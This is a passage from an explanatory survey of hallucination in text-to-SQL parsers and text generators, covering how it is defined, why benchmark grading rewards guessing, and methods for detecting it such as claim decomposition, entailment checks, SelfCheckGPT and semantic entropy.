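*Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* (Moore, Verma and Dutt, 2026) presents rules that assign Qu and colleagues' six types automatically, since classifying thousands of queries by hand takes a long time. The rules compare each query with the schema and the reference query. For example, a column that the reference doesn't use counts as attribute overanalysis, and having more joins than the reference counts as join redundancy.

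This can go wrong when a correct query differs from the reference. Take the shop's `Orders` table and the question "How many orders were placed in 2023?" The reference has the condition `year = 2023`. A model might write this instead:

```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM Orders
WHERE date >= '2023-01-01' AND date < '2024-01-01';
```

This query counts the same orders, but under the published rules it would get three hallucination labels. It uses a column that the reference doesn't (attribute overanalysis), contains different values (value misrepresentation), and has an additional `AND` (clause abuse).

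The rules can also miss a serious mistake. If a model leaves `DESC` out of the query for the tallest player, the database sorts from shortest to tallest and returns the shortest player. The query contains no extra column, clause, join or value, so none of the rules would apply.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can overlook equivalent queries, and call the labels indicators rather than definitive judgements. They used the labels to study whether a fault in a complicated query had already appeared in simpler versions of it. They broke 500 queries from BIRD into sequences of simpler, executable queries, 1,384 in total. GPT-4o-mini wrote a question for each, and five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini, tried to answer the questions.

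A hallucination is *recurrent* if the same type appears at an earlier step and again in the final query, and *emergent* if it appears only in the final query. For most types, the final query was more likely to contain the hallucination if an earlier query did. Clause abuse was the exception and often appeared only in the final query. When the models could see the earlier questions and their own answers, recurrence mostly went up and emergence mostly went down. Average execution accuracy hardly changed, at 38.3% without this history and 37.6% with it.

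One explanation is that a model with access to its earlier work reuses it, mistakes included. But part of the recurrence may come from the rules, which flag certain quotation marks from another version of SQL as a schema contradiction. A model that habitually uses those marks would get the same label at every step without inventing a name. This may also help explain why schema contradiction was one of the two most common types here, even though Shen and colleagues found so few invented names.

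### Hard cases

The extra column in the query for the tallest player is the kind of fault Qu and colleagues found most often. Such a query fails on execution accuracy because its result differs from the reference. *SERL-SQL* (2026) also lists a query that filters the data correctly but returns one extra column as a semantic error. Someone who asks a chatbot about the tallest player would probably welcome the height, but a program that expects a single column might break, and an extra column of salaries or diagnoses could breach privacy. The question alone is not enough to determine which columns are acceptable. Shen and colleagues have a category for questions that leave the form of the output unclear, and they do not count these cases as errors. It seems odd to call the extra height a hallucination, since the column exists, the height is accurate and the player is the right one.

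The condition `gender = 'M'` is closer to what most people would call a hallucination, because the model has generated a value that isn't in the data. Because values are not symbols in a SQL database, the query passes any check on its table and column names. It runs and returns nothing, and the user may conclude that there are no male superheroes with blue hair.

Shen and colleagues found 339 errors in which a query looked for a value that the column cannot contain, more than three times the number of invented names and functions. In one case the query looked for "legal" in a column whose values are "Legal", "Banned" and "Restricted". Not all 339 were invented values, because sometimes the value was right and the model had chosen the wrong column. A person who had never seen the table might well have guessed "legal" too, but the guess is harder to excuse if the prompt listed the column's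 values.

A hallucinated name can also be one that exists in another system. The function `YEAR` exists in MySQL but not in SQLite, the system that Shen and colleagues used, and they classify it as a function hallucination. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) tested models on writing queries for an imaginary knowledge graph with its own identifiers, and some of the queries contained the correct Wikidata identifiers instead. When checking a query, these count as invented symbols because the database doesn't have them. But "invented" is a misleading description of what the model did, since it remembered the identifiers correctly and used them in the wrong place.

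### More than an error?

Most of this research uses "hallucination" to mean little more than "error", and a term that broad doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. Bacciu and colleagues' four classes cover practically every way in which a parser can fail. *OpenSearch-SQL* (2025) includes typos, ignored instructions and even differences caused by random token sampling. Rumiantsau and Fokeev write that a wrong answer and a hallucinated one are often the same event. But Shen and colleagues, who distinguish 27 types of error, use the word only for invented functions and names.

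Qu and colleagues defend the distinction, though they call it subtle. They note that a hallucination need not cause an error, since a query with an unnecessary join can return the right result. They also argue that one can detect a hallucination while the model is still choosing tables, before the query has returned anything. Both points are true, but they broaden the term. A query that returns the right result through unnecessary steps is inefficient, and it is hard to see what calling it a hallucination adds.

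Limiting "hallucination" to invented names has more to recommend it, because these errors share a cause, that the model could not see or did not use the list of real names, and have an obvious remedy. Another option is to reserve the word for queries that run and look right but mislead the user, much as Kim and colleagues reserve it for confident errors in text. Bacciu and colleagues lean towards this use in their appendix, where they describe hallucinated queries as appearing valid, although their fourth class then fits badly.

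Ontology gaps are the best argument for using the word "hallucination" as well as "error". Researchers usually identify errors by comparing a query with a correct one, but when there is an ontology gap, no correct query exists and the parser is wrong to write any query at all. Calling this an "error" is accurate but suggests that choosing better symbols would have helped. The BIRD and Spider figures don't measure how often this happens, because every question in those benchmarks has a reference query.

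## What the two notions share and where they differ

Bacciu and colleagues write in their Appendix A that a parser hallucinates when it misinterprets the question and produces a query that looks valid but differs in substance from the reference query, whereas a text generator hallucinates when it produces statements that its input does not justify.

The appendix concerns text generators that take a "meaning representation", a formal expression of some content, and put that content into words. This is the reverse of semantic parsing. Van Deemter's restaurant descriptions are generated this way, but a chatbot's answers from memory are not.

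### Misreading and making things up

Bacciu and colleagues write that models typically hallucinate either by adding information unrelated to the input or by confusing one symbol or word with another. They treat both errors as misunderstandings of the input. Both occur in generated text and in generated queries.

Text generators can misread their source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an article in which a company missed analysts' expectations and a summary in which it exceeded them. The summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor also took his name and office from its article. The translation networks in the earlier experiments made little use of the original sentence when they hallucinated, which is a failure to read it.

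Parsers also invent things, such as the function `DIVIDE` or a condition that nobody asked for. If a model adds `AND amount > 0` to the query for the number of orders in 2023, the count silently leaves out free orders. When Bacciu and colleagues analysed their own parser's mistakes, they counted both the symbols it had wrongly added and those it had left out.

The appendix's requirement that a query capture the full meaning of the question still holds, and few kinds of text have to meet such a standard. A summary may leave out most of its article, but a query about whether Columbus died of Covid before 2020 has to include Covid. Van Deemter's two-way test suits queries well, though it suits summaries badly, because a query should contain everything in the question and nothing else.

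The appendix's definition also has a gap, because it compares the query with a reference, and nobody can write a reference for a question that really goes beyond the ontology. Bacciu and colleagues had references even for their simulated ontology gaps, since they had only hidden the symbols from the parser. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of problematic database questions, instead uses the set $f(q, D, K)$ of all queries that correctly answer question $q$ on database $D$, given background knowledge $K$. The question is unanswerable if this set is empty, and ambiguous if it contains at least two queries that are not equivalent. One can then call a query wrong because it lies outside the set, without saying what the parser should have written.

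### One definition for both

Liu and colleagues propose a definition meant to cover every use of the word. They argue that anyone who calls an output a hallucination relies on three things, usually without stating them:

- a *reference world* $W$, which fixes what is true for the task
- a *view* $V$, the part of that world that the model can see
- a *conflict policy* $P$, which settles which source wins when sources disagree

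Together these assign every claim $c$ made in response to an input $x$ one of three values, true, false or unknown. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims that a user can observe in the output $y$, then $y$ is a hallucination exactly when

$$\exists\, c \in C(y):\quad T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

So one false claim is enough. Liu and colleagues fill in the scheme for a summary of an earnings report and for a chatbot asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. They do not treat SQL, but a query for France's crime rate can go in a third column:

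| | Summary | Chatbot answer | SQL query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference world | The facts in the article | Real-world facts, here the official Nobel records | The schema, and what the user meant |
| View | The whole article | None; the model relies on memory | The question, and as much of the schema as the prompt contains |
| Conflict policy | The article overrides outside knowledge | The real world overrides the model's memory | The schema overrides any names that the question suggests |
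| False claim | The company exceeded expectations | Haruki Murakami won (Jon Fosse did) | Depends on what one takes the query to claim |

The last cell is the difficult one. Liu and colleagues' closest case is a software agent told to click the "Submit" button on a payment page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The model outputs a command to click a button with the identifier `submit-btn`. Although a command is not a statement, Liu and colleagues read into it the false claim that such a button exists. Similarly, `SELECT crime_rate FROM Countries` implies that there is a column called `crime_rate`. An invented symbol therefore fits the definition well.

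A query that misuses a real table or column implies nothing false about the database. For example, `SELECT population FROM Countries` implies only that the table and column exist, and they do. If the user wanted something else, the query counts as a hallucination only if we add the claim that it matches the user's question. Liu and colleagues let whoever designs an evaluation choose the claims, so their definition permits this addition but doesn't require it. Omitting it would exclude the queries most likely to mislead people.

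The definition also works poorly for text. Ji and colleagues count the summary that placed the vaccine trials in China as an extrinsic hallucination, but under this definition it is not a hallucination, because the truth value of its claim is "unknown". Liu and colleagues could avoid this with a rule from their earnings example, which treats the article as a complete description of events. However, this closed-world assumption would classify true additions as false. The same rule is harmless for a schema, because a column that the schema does not list does not exist.

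In their commentary, Liu and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for a wrong picture of the world, and exclude cases where a model may register its uncertainty but answers anyway because it was trained to. Their formula makes no such exception because it depends only on the output. Under the commentary's definition, a parser trained always to write a query might or might not count as hallucinating. The formula is easier to use because it doesn't require knowing what happened inside the model.

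### How errors arise in training

Liu and colleagues want to set training incentives aside, but others consider them central. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offers one explanation for why training on text produces errors and another for why later training does not remove them.

The first explanation connects writing with judging. Take all plausible texts and divide them into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. Now set up a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the items are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random. The language model can take this test if one counts a text as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

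$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

The terms are:

- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that the model gets wrong.
- $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
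- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and the total that they have in the training distribution.

The proof treats the two kinds of mistake on the test separately. An error that the model accepts has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ but makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. If the valid texts that the model rejects make up a share $q$ of the training distribution, they make up $q/2$ of the test. The model must then give rejected texts a total probability of at least $q-\delta$. The valid texts among them have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, because each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and the rest falls on errors.

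For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The middle term is therefore 2/364, or about 0.005, in the version of the theorem that includes questions. If the model gets 10% of the test wrong and is perfectly calibrated, it must answer wrongly at least 19% of the time.

Calibration is a natural result of this training, since a model with a large $\delta$ could reduce its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Arbitrary facts make the test hard. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training data contain no errors and many examples of "I don't know". Models rarely get capitals wrong, because most capitals appear many times.

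The theorem doesn't require the texts to be English, so it applies to queries too. Wikidata's identifiers are as arbitrary as birthdays, which may be why GPT-4o got so few of them right without a list. Column names, by contrast, often follow patterns, and a model with the schema in its prompt can copy them. But the theorem explains little about ontology gaps. It assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, which is false when every training question has a query and some users' questions don't. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of mismatch as a separate source of error.

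### Why guessing pays

The second explanation is grading, and it applies almost unchanged to queries. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Abstaining always scores zero. Since at least one of the finitely many possible answers is correct, at least one must have a probability above zero of being correct, and giving that answer has a positive expected score.

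Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), their revised paper, shows the effect of such scoring in an experiment with 4,326 factual questions. They had a model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This cut errors, but it also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the precaution. With a penalty of one point per error, the same precaution raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

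Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ can then expect

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p>t$. A penalty of three points makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

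Execution accuracy is the same kind of right-or-wrong grading, since a system that declines to write a query scores zero. The proof also assumes that every question has a correct answer other than abstaining. Text-to-SQL benchmarks such as Spider and BIRD guarantee this by design. The assumption fails for a question that the ontology does not cover, and guessing then gains nothing. But these benchmarks contain no such questions, so a developer who tunes a parser on them never learns how much harm guessing does.

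*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which half of the test questions have no correct query. A system earns one point for a correct query or for declining an unanswerable question, and nothing for declining an answerable one. It loses $c$ points for a wrong query or for any query on an unanswerable question. With no penalty, the best system on the Spider portion scored 75%. With $c = 10$, the same system scored −40%, whereas declining every question would have scored 50%.

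### Training without a way out

Parsers like Bacciu and colleagues' have a more basic problem than bad incentives, because their training data, KQA Pro, contains no abstentions. Kalai and colleagues' theorem allows for training data full of them. Even when Bacciu and colleagues added a symbol for declining, the parser did not learn to use it on new gaps.

Question-answering researchers dealt with the same problem earlier than text-to-SQL researchers. As Bacciu and colleagues point out, the first version of SQuAD, a dataset of questions about paragraphs, was built on the assumption that every answer was in the paragraph. The second version, in 2018, added questions that have no answer. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) still leaves unanswerable questions out of its test sets, but recommends that future work include them in both training and test sets.

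Current general-purpose models can decline in plain English, but they often fail to notice that a question is flawed. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 1,800 flawed questions, which GPT-5.1 had made by altering sound questions or their schemas. Some were ambiguous, some contradicted themselves and others needed data that the schema lacked. A model asked about "person with id 5", for example, might silently take "person" to mean an actor. The format explicitly allowed an empty answer with an explanation, but with an ordinary prompt the models noticed only 32% of the flaws on average. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, noticed 49%.

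Warnings in the prompt helped models detect flawed questions, but could come with refusals of sound ones. When told that the question might contain errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 71% of the flaws and still wrote queries for nearly all of the sound original questions. When told that the question was flawed, GPT-5.4 detected 98% of the flaws but wrote queries for only 22% of the sound questions. The habit of always answering therefore depends partly on instructions, though it is much harder to get a model to decline the right questions than to get it to decline at all.

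### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that no amount of data or care can remove hallucination from a system that has to cope with an unbounded world, by which he means one where the future may not resemble the past and nobody can list the system's tasks in advance. He notes that his "closed world" is not the closed-world assumption in logic, so his argument is not about missing flights or missing symbols. The nearest equivalent in semantic parsing is that a finite schema has to serve an unlimited range of questions.

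Xu argues that many different rules fit a model's finite training examples equally well but disagree about everything else. Without some assumption about which cases will come up, there is no reason to prefer one rule to another, a result known as the "No Free Lunch" theorem. Whichever rule the model learns, some future case can therefore prove it wrong. Xu calls such errors *false generalisation* and considers them inevitable. He distinguishes them from *false memorisation*, where the model contradicts its own training data. Further training could in principle correct errors of this second kind.

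Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable because a model can always say "I don't know". Their example is a program that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It answers what it can look up or calculate, declines everything else and never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of their paper, draws the same conclusion. Xu anticipates this argument and replies that a system that knows that $1+1=2$ and that $x \times 2 = x + x$ should work out $1 \times 2$, and that a system that answers only from its records is just a database.

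The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and both can be right. Kalai and colleagues show that a system can avoid every error if it gives up enough usefulness, while Xu shows that a system that draws conclusions beyond its records will sometimes be wrong.

Xu's argument does not establish how often errors must occur. He reports a counter-argument by Suzuki and colleagues, who prove that with enough good data and suitable algorithms the probability of hallucination can come arbitrarily close to zero. Xu accepts this for cases that resemble the training data. His argument also does not cover the made-up crime rate. The false generalisations he describes are failures to reach an answer that a person could have inferred, and nobody can infer France's crime rate from its population and its capital. A model can decline that question without giving up any useful reasoning. Xu writes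 that many supposedly inevitable wrong answers can be avoided this way.

He also argues that training a second model to catch the errors only moves the problem, because the detector must generalise too. That is a fair point about trained detectors, but it does not apply to looking up a column name in a schema, which requires no generalisation.

### Asserting and asking

The most important difference between the two notions is that a sentence asserts something and a query does not. "The population of France is 68 million" is either true or false. A query for France's population is a request, which can be unwanted or badly worded but not false. If it is the wrong request, the database may still answer it correctly, giving a true answer to a question the user didn't ask.

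This separates two things that go together in a chatbot's answer. A query can be right although the answer is false, because someone entered the wrong figure in the database. It can also be wrong although the answer is right. Suppose the shop's `Orders` table contains only orders from 2023, and a model leaves out the condition on the year:

```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM Orders;
```

The count is correct today and will be wrong after the first order in January. Sullutrone and colleagues' notion of equivalence covers this case, because it treats two queries as different if they return different results in at least one possible state of the database. A query therefore has to be right for every possible state of the database, while a sentence about the shop's orders has to be right only about the orders that exist.

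The two also differ in what the output is checked against. A summary can be checked against its source and a chatbot's crime rate against official statistics, but a query has to be checked against what the user meant, which may not be written down anywhere. In an example from Sullutrone and colleagues, a parser asked to "list recent courses" has to choose a date that the user never gave. The same problem occurs in text. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They admit that their theory cannot treat this as an error, because the question alone does not settle which phones the user meant. But the user can see the misunderstanding because the answer mentions mobile phones, whereas a bare number from a database would give no such clue.

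A chatbot can also express doubt by writing "probably" or "I'm not sure", and Kim and colleagues' definition of hallucination depends on whether it does. SQL has no equivalent wording, so a query containing a parser's second-best guess looks as definite as one containing its best.

### From a wrong query to a false sentence

Many systems do not show the user a raw result. They pass it to a second model, which writes the reply. The example of France's crime rate then goes through four steps:

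1. The user asks, "What is the crime rate of France?"
2. The parser, having no symbol for crime rate, writes the query for the population.
3. The database engine runs the query and returns 68 million.
4. The second model receives the question and the number, and writes, "The crime rate of France is 68 million."

No statement before the last step is false. The query in step 2 is a mistranslation, but the number in step 3 is an accurate population figure. Step 4 attaches the description from the question to that number, and the result is false. The reply is a hallucination by Liu and colleagues' definition because it contains a false claim that the user can observe.

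Yet the second model was faithful to its source. It was given a question and a query result, and it reported the result as the answer to the question. Someone who checked the reply only against that source would find it well supported. The falsehood appears in the second model's reply, but the parser's mistake caused it. Rewriting the second model's instructions might get it to flag such an absurd figure, but that would not help if the parser had chosen the unemployment rate and the reply gave a plausible crime rate of 7%.

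Showing the second model the query might help, at least in SQL, where it could detect the word `population`. In SPARQL, it would have to interpret the identifier `wdt:P1082`.

An invented symbol can lead to a false sentence in the same way. If a query uses a made-up property and returns nothing, the second model may write that France has no recorded crime.

The conversion does not need a second model. If the software displays only "68 million" below the user's question, nobody has written a false sentence, but the user will read the number as the crime rate because it appears where the answer should be. The distinction between asserting and asking therefore applies to the query rather than the whole system, since a person who never sees the query gets a false answer in either case.

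### What the user sees

Whether users can catch a mistake depends partly on what they see. They can read a false sentence, although they may have no way of knowing that it is false, but they usually don't see a wrong query. Rumiantsau and Fokeev use the term *silent hallucination* for a wrong query that runs without an error and gives a result the user trusts. *Query Carefully* (2025), a study of questions to a cancer database, warns that users may also take the output for a correct answer when the question is unanswerable.

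The obvious remedy is to show the user the query. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) describes checking the SQL against the question as the only way for a user to detect errors. It also cites earlier findings that users struggle to find mistakes in generated SQL, especially complicated mistakes of meaning. One older proposal is to translate the query back into ordinary language, so that the user would read "population of France" above the number. A user who can understand the query has an advantage over the reader of a chatbot's answer, because they need no knowledge of French crime statistics to see that the query retrieves the population.

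| Output | What the system produces | What it should agree with | Typical failure | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary or translation | Text based on a source | The source | A statement that contradicts the source or has no support in it | The text, and sometimes the source |
| Chatbot answer from memory | A statement about the world | The facts | A confident falsehood | The statement, but no evidence for it |
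| Database query | A request | The user's meaning and the schema | Real symbols that ask for something else, or invented ones | Often only the result |
| Reply written from a query result | A statement about the world | The facts, as well as the question and the result | An accurate figure with the wrong description | The statement, but usually not the query |

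## How text is checked for hallucination

Ji and colleagues' example of a news text dates the US approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun. Suppose a model has read that text and writes:

> The US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021. The pioneering American company Merck makes it. Clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun in China.

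The first sentence gives the wrong year. The other two are true, since Merck makes the vaccine and trials in China began in 2020, but the article mentions neither Merck nor China. A faithfulness check should therefore flag all three sentences, while a factuality check should flag only the first. Checking methods differ mainly in the evidence they use, and some use only the model's own answers.

### Splitting the text into claims

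Many fact-checking systems start by breaking a text into *atomic claims*, statements small enough to be true or false on their own. They then look for evidence on each claim and combine the verdicts. *DecMetrics* (2025) lists FActScore, FacTool and SAFE, from 2023 and 2024, as systems of this kind. The paragraph about vaccines could yield five claims:

| Claim | According to the article | In fact |
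|---|---|---|
| The US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021 | Contradicted | False |
| Merck makes the first Ebola vaccine | Not mentioned | True |
| Merck is an American company | Not mentioned | True |
| Clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun | Supported | True |
| Some of these trials are in China | Not mentioned | True |

The article supports one claim in five, although four in five are true.

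The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) limits claims to facts that an outside fact-checker could verify, which excludes opinions such as "pioneering". It has a "buried fact" rule for sentences that mix fact and opinion, such as "The innovative Company X released Product Y". Under that rule, the claim about Merck would presumably be kept without the word "pioneering". An opinion that the text attributes to someone counts as a fact about that person, so "Critics described the movie as thrilling" becomes the claim that critics expressed a positive view.

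The score also depends on how finely the text is split into claims. One could split the first claim into four: the regulator approved a vaccine, it was for Ebola, it was the first, and the approval came in 2021. The paragraph would then contain seven true claims out of eight instead of four out of five, and its score would rise from 80% to 88% without any change to the text. *DecMetrics* warns of this effect and adds that splitting can produce claims that are true but no longer represent the original.

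Very small claims can also lose their context. For example, "the approval came in 2021" can't be checked without knowing which approval it refers to. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests giving the checker the whole original claim along with each fragment. *ElementCheck* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model rate how much a sentence would benefit from splitting, so that simple sentences can stay whole.

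The next step is to check each claim against evidence. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a model the question, a reference answer, the retrieved documents and one claim. The model labels the claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only "supported" counts in the claim's favour. If the search finds nothing on who makes the vaccine, the true claim about Merck counts as unsupported. Worse, the search could return a document about the German company also called Merck, which would seem to refute "American".

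Finally, the system combines the verdicts on each claim into one verdict on the whole text. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes two rules for this. Under a majority vote, the paragraph about vaccines passes if the documents confirm the four true claims. Under the stricter rule, a single refuted claim refutes the whole text. If no claim is refuted but at least one lacks enough evidence, the text is left undecided. The strict rule makes more sense for a paragraph that a doctor will rely on, but almost any long text will fail it.

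This procedure needs a collection of documents and a way to search it. For the three sentences about vaccines, it uses one model call to split the text into five claims, then a search and another model call for each claim. It misses errors that also appear in the documents. It also misses misleading omissions because it checks each claim separately, so a half-truth like van Deemter's boast about a permanent job passes.

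### Testing whether a source entails the text

When the text has a source, as a summary does, no search is needed. A *natural language inference* model takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Entailment here is van Deemter's relation "follows from", but a trained network estimates it instead of deducing it. With the article as the premise and each sentence about vaccines as a hypothesis, the model should label the first sentence a contradiction and the other two neutral.

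The third sentence is partly right, since trials have begun, but a single verdict on the whole sentence would not show this. *CLATTER* (2025) therefore has a model split a claim into parts and test each one. If any part is neutral or contradicted, the whole claim counts as unsupported.

Entailment checks are fairly cheap because small models can do them. They can't detect an error in the source itself. They also raise false alarms when researchers use them to test factuality, which happens because many datasets supply only a short reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured the effect. For an answer $a$ and reference answers $R$, they write the two standards as

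$$\text{unfaithful:}\quad \exists\,c\in \mathrm{claims}(a):\; R\not\models c$$

$$\text{incorrect:}\quad \exists\,c\in \mathrm{claims}(a):\; R\models\neg c \;\text{ or }\; c \text{ is specific and false}$$

If the reference is "2019" and the model answers "The US regulator approved it in 2019, and Merck makes it", the answer is correct but unfaithful to the reference.

They collected 900 answers from three small models to 300 questions, and a person labelled each answer by the factual standard. To compare labels they used Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects for agreement by chance:

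$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Two people who agree on 90% of items when chance would give 50% have a $\kappa$ of 0.8. A second person labelled 300 of the answers, and the $\kappa$ between the two people was 0.81. The entailment model, with the reference answer as its premise, had a $\kappa$ between 0.03 and 0.05, which is hardly better than chance. At least 98% of its errors were false alarms.

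This doesn't count against entailment checks on summaries, where the premise is a whole article and unsupported additions are what one wants to find.

### Measuring similarity

Researchers long labelled answers with simpler scores such as ROUGE, which counts the words that an answer shares with a reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with human judgements on 200 answers and found that it missed many errors, though most of the answers it flagged were wrong. ROUGE can miss an error because a wrong answer may differ from the reference by only one word, as "approved in 2021" does from "approved in 2019". Model judges came much closer to the human labels, and recent studies tend to use them instead.

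*Embeddings* are a more refined version of the same idea. A network turns each text into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Software can then measure how close an answer is to its source.

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested how well this detects hallucinations. He combined embedding similarity with an entailment score and a word-level similarity score, and set the alarm threshold so that it would catch about 95% of the hallucinations in each dataset. The share of faithful answers that also set off the alarm was:

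| Dataset | Where the hallucinations came from | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Answers and summaries by several models | 88% |
| HaluEval | Wrong answers by ChatGPT | 100% |

On HaluEval, the detector caught nearly every hallucination by flagging almost every answer. Newer embeddings from OpenAI did no better. Sinha also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. It wrongly flagged only 7% of the faithful ones, but it caught 67% of the hallucinations instead of 95%. Sinha estimates that embeddings, with the threshold relaxed to catch a similar share of hallucinations, would still have wrongly flagged about 78% of the faithful answers.

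He concludes that swapped answers are easy to detect because they are off topic, whereas real hallucinations stay close to the source. That seems right about swapped answers, but HaluEval is a poor example of real hallucinations. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) point out that HaluEval's makers had a model write wrong answers on purpose. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on HaluEval, and it reached an F1 score of 0.996. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of errors caught.) The texts therefore contain a strong signal that similarity scores don't pick up.

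RAGTruth is better evidence for Sinha's conclusion because its errors occurred naturally. The 50% false-alarm rate on WikiBio means little because it is based on so few passages. Of the 238 passages in WikiBio, 92% are hallucinations, which leaves about 19 faithful ones and only nine or ten false alarms.

Similarity scores are still used because they are cheap to compute. Sinha's whole study cost less than a dollar in computing. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* filters new answers by multiplying a retrieved document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim. Such a score can show that a document is about the Ebola vaccine, but it may barely change if the claim has the wrong year.

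### Sampling several answers

When a chatbot answers from memory, there is no source to check the answer against. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) proposed comparing the answer with the same model's other answers to the same question. A fact the model learned in training should appear in each answer, whereas invented details should vary.

They generate one main response and then $N=20$ more to the same prompt, with a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random. In their most accurate version, a model then reads each sentence $i$ of the main response next to each sample $n$ and answers whether the sample supports the sentence. With $x_i^n=0$ for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for anything else, the sentence's score is

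$$S(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_i^n$$

If five of the twenty samples support the approval in 2021 and fifteen don't, the sentence scores 0.75.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, the same WikiBio passages that Sinha used later. The passages' average scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings when they used twenty samples, and 0.76 when they used four. The correlation rose to 0.86 when they replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, which suggests it is better to check against evidence where it exists.

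The method needs no documents and no access to the network's internals, but it takes a lot of computation. A passage had eight sentences on average, so comparing each sentence with twenty samples took about 160 model calls. Manakul and colleagues suggested using entailment models instead, which were nearly as accurate and needed less computation.

Later versions of SelfCheckGPT change what they compare. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) checks single facts instead of sentences, and *SelfCheck-Eval* combines several modules, including one that looks for words that are unusual among the samples. Newer tests of the original SelfCheckGPT have been less encouraging. Chen and colleagues ran it on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, with GPT-4-mini and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It caught over 90% of the wrong answers, but only 21% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Their figures imply that about 18%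 of all the answers were wrong, so its precision was only slightly better than if it had flagged every answer.

### Semantic entropy

Two samples can differ in wording and still agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. They sample ten answers and put two of them in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. If $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to question $x$ falls into group $c$, the semantic entropy is

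$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

The standard version calculates these probabilities from the model's token probabilities. A simpler one, which works about as well, uses the share of the samples in each group. Suppose that ten answers to "When did the US regulator approve the first Ebola vaccine?" include five for 2019, three for 2021 and two for 2020. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}=-(0.5\ln 0.5+0.3\ln 0.3+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 1.03$$

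If all ten answers gave the same year, the entropy would be 0, and if they gave ten different years, it would be $\ln 10\approx 2.30$. Without grouping answers by meaning, ten different ways of writing "2019" would also score 2.30.

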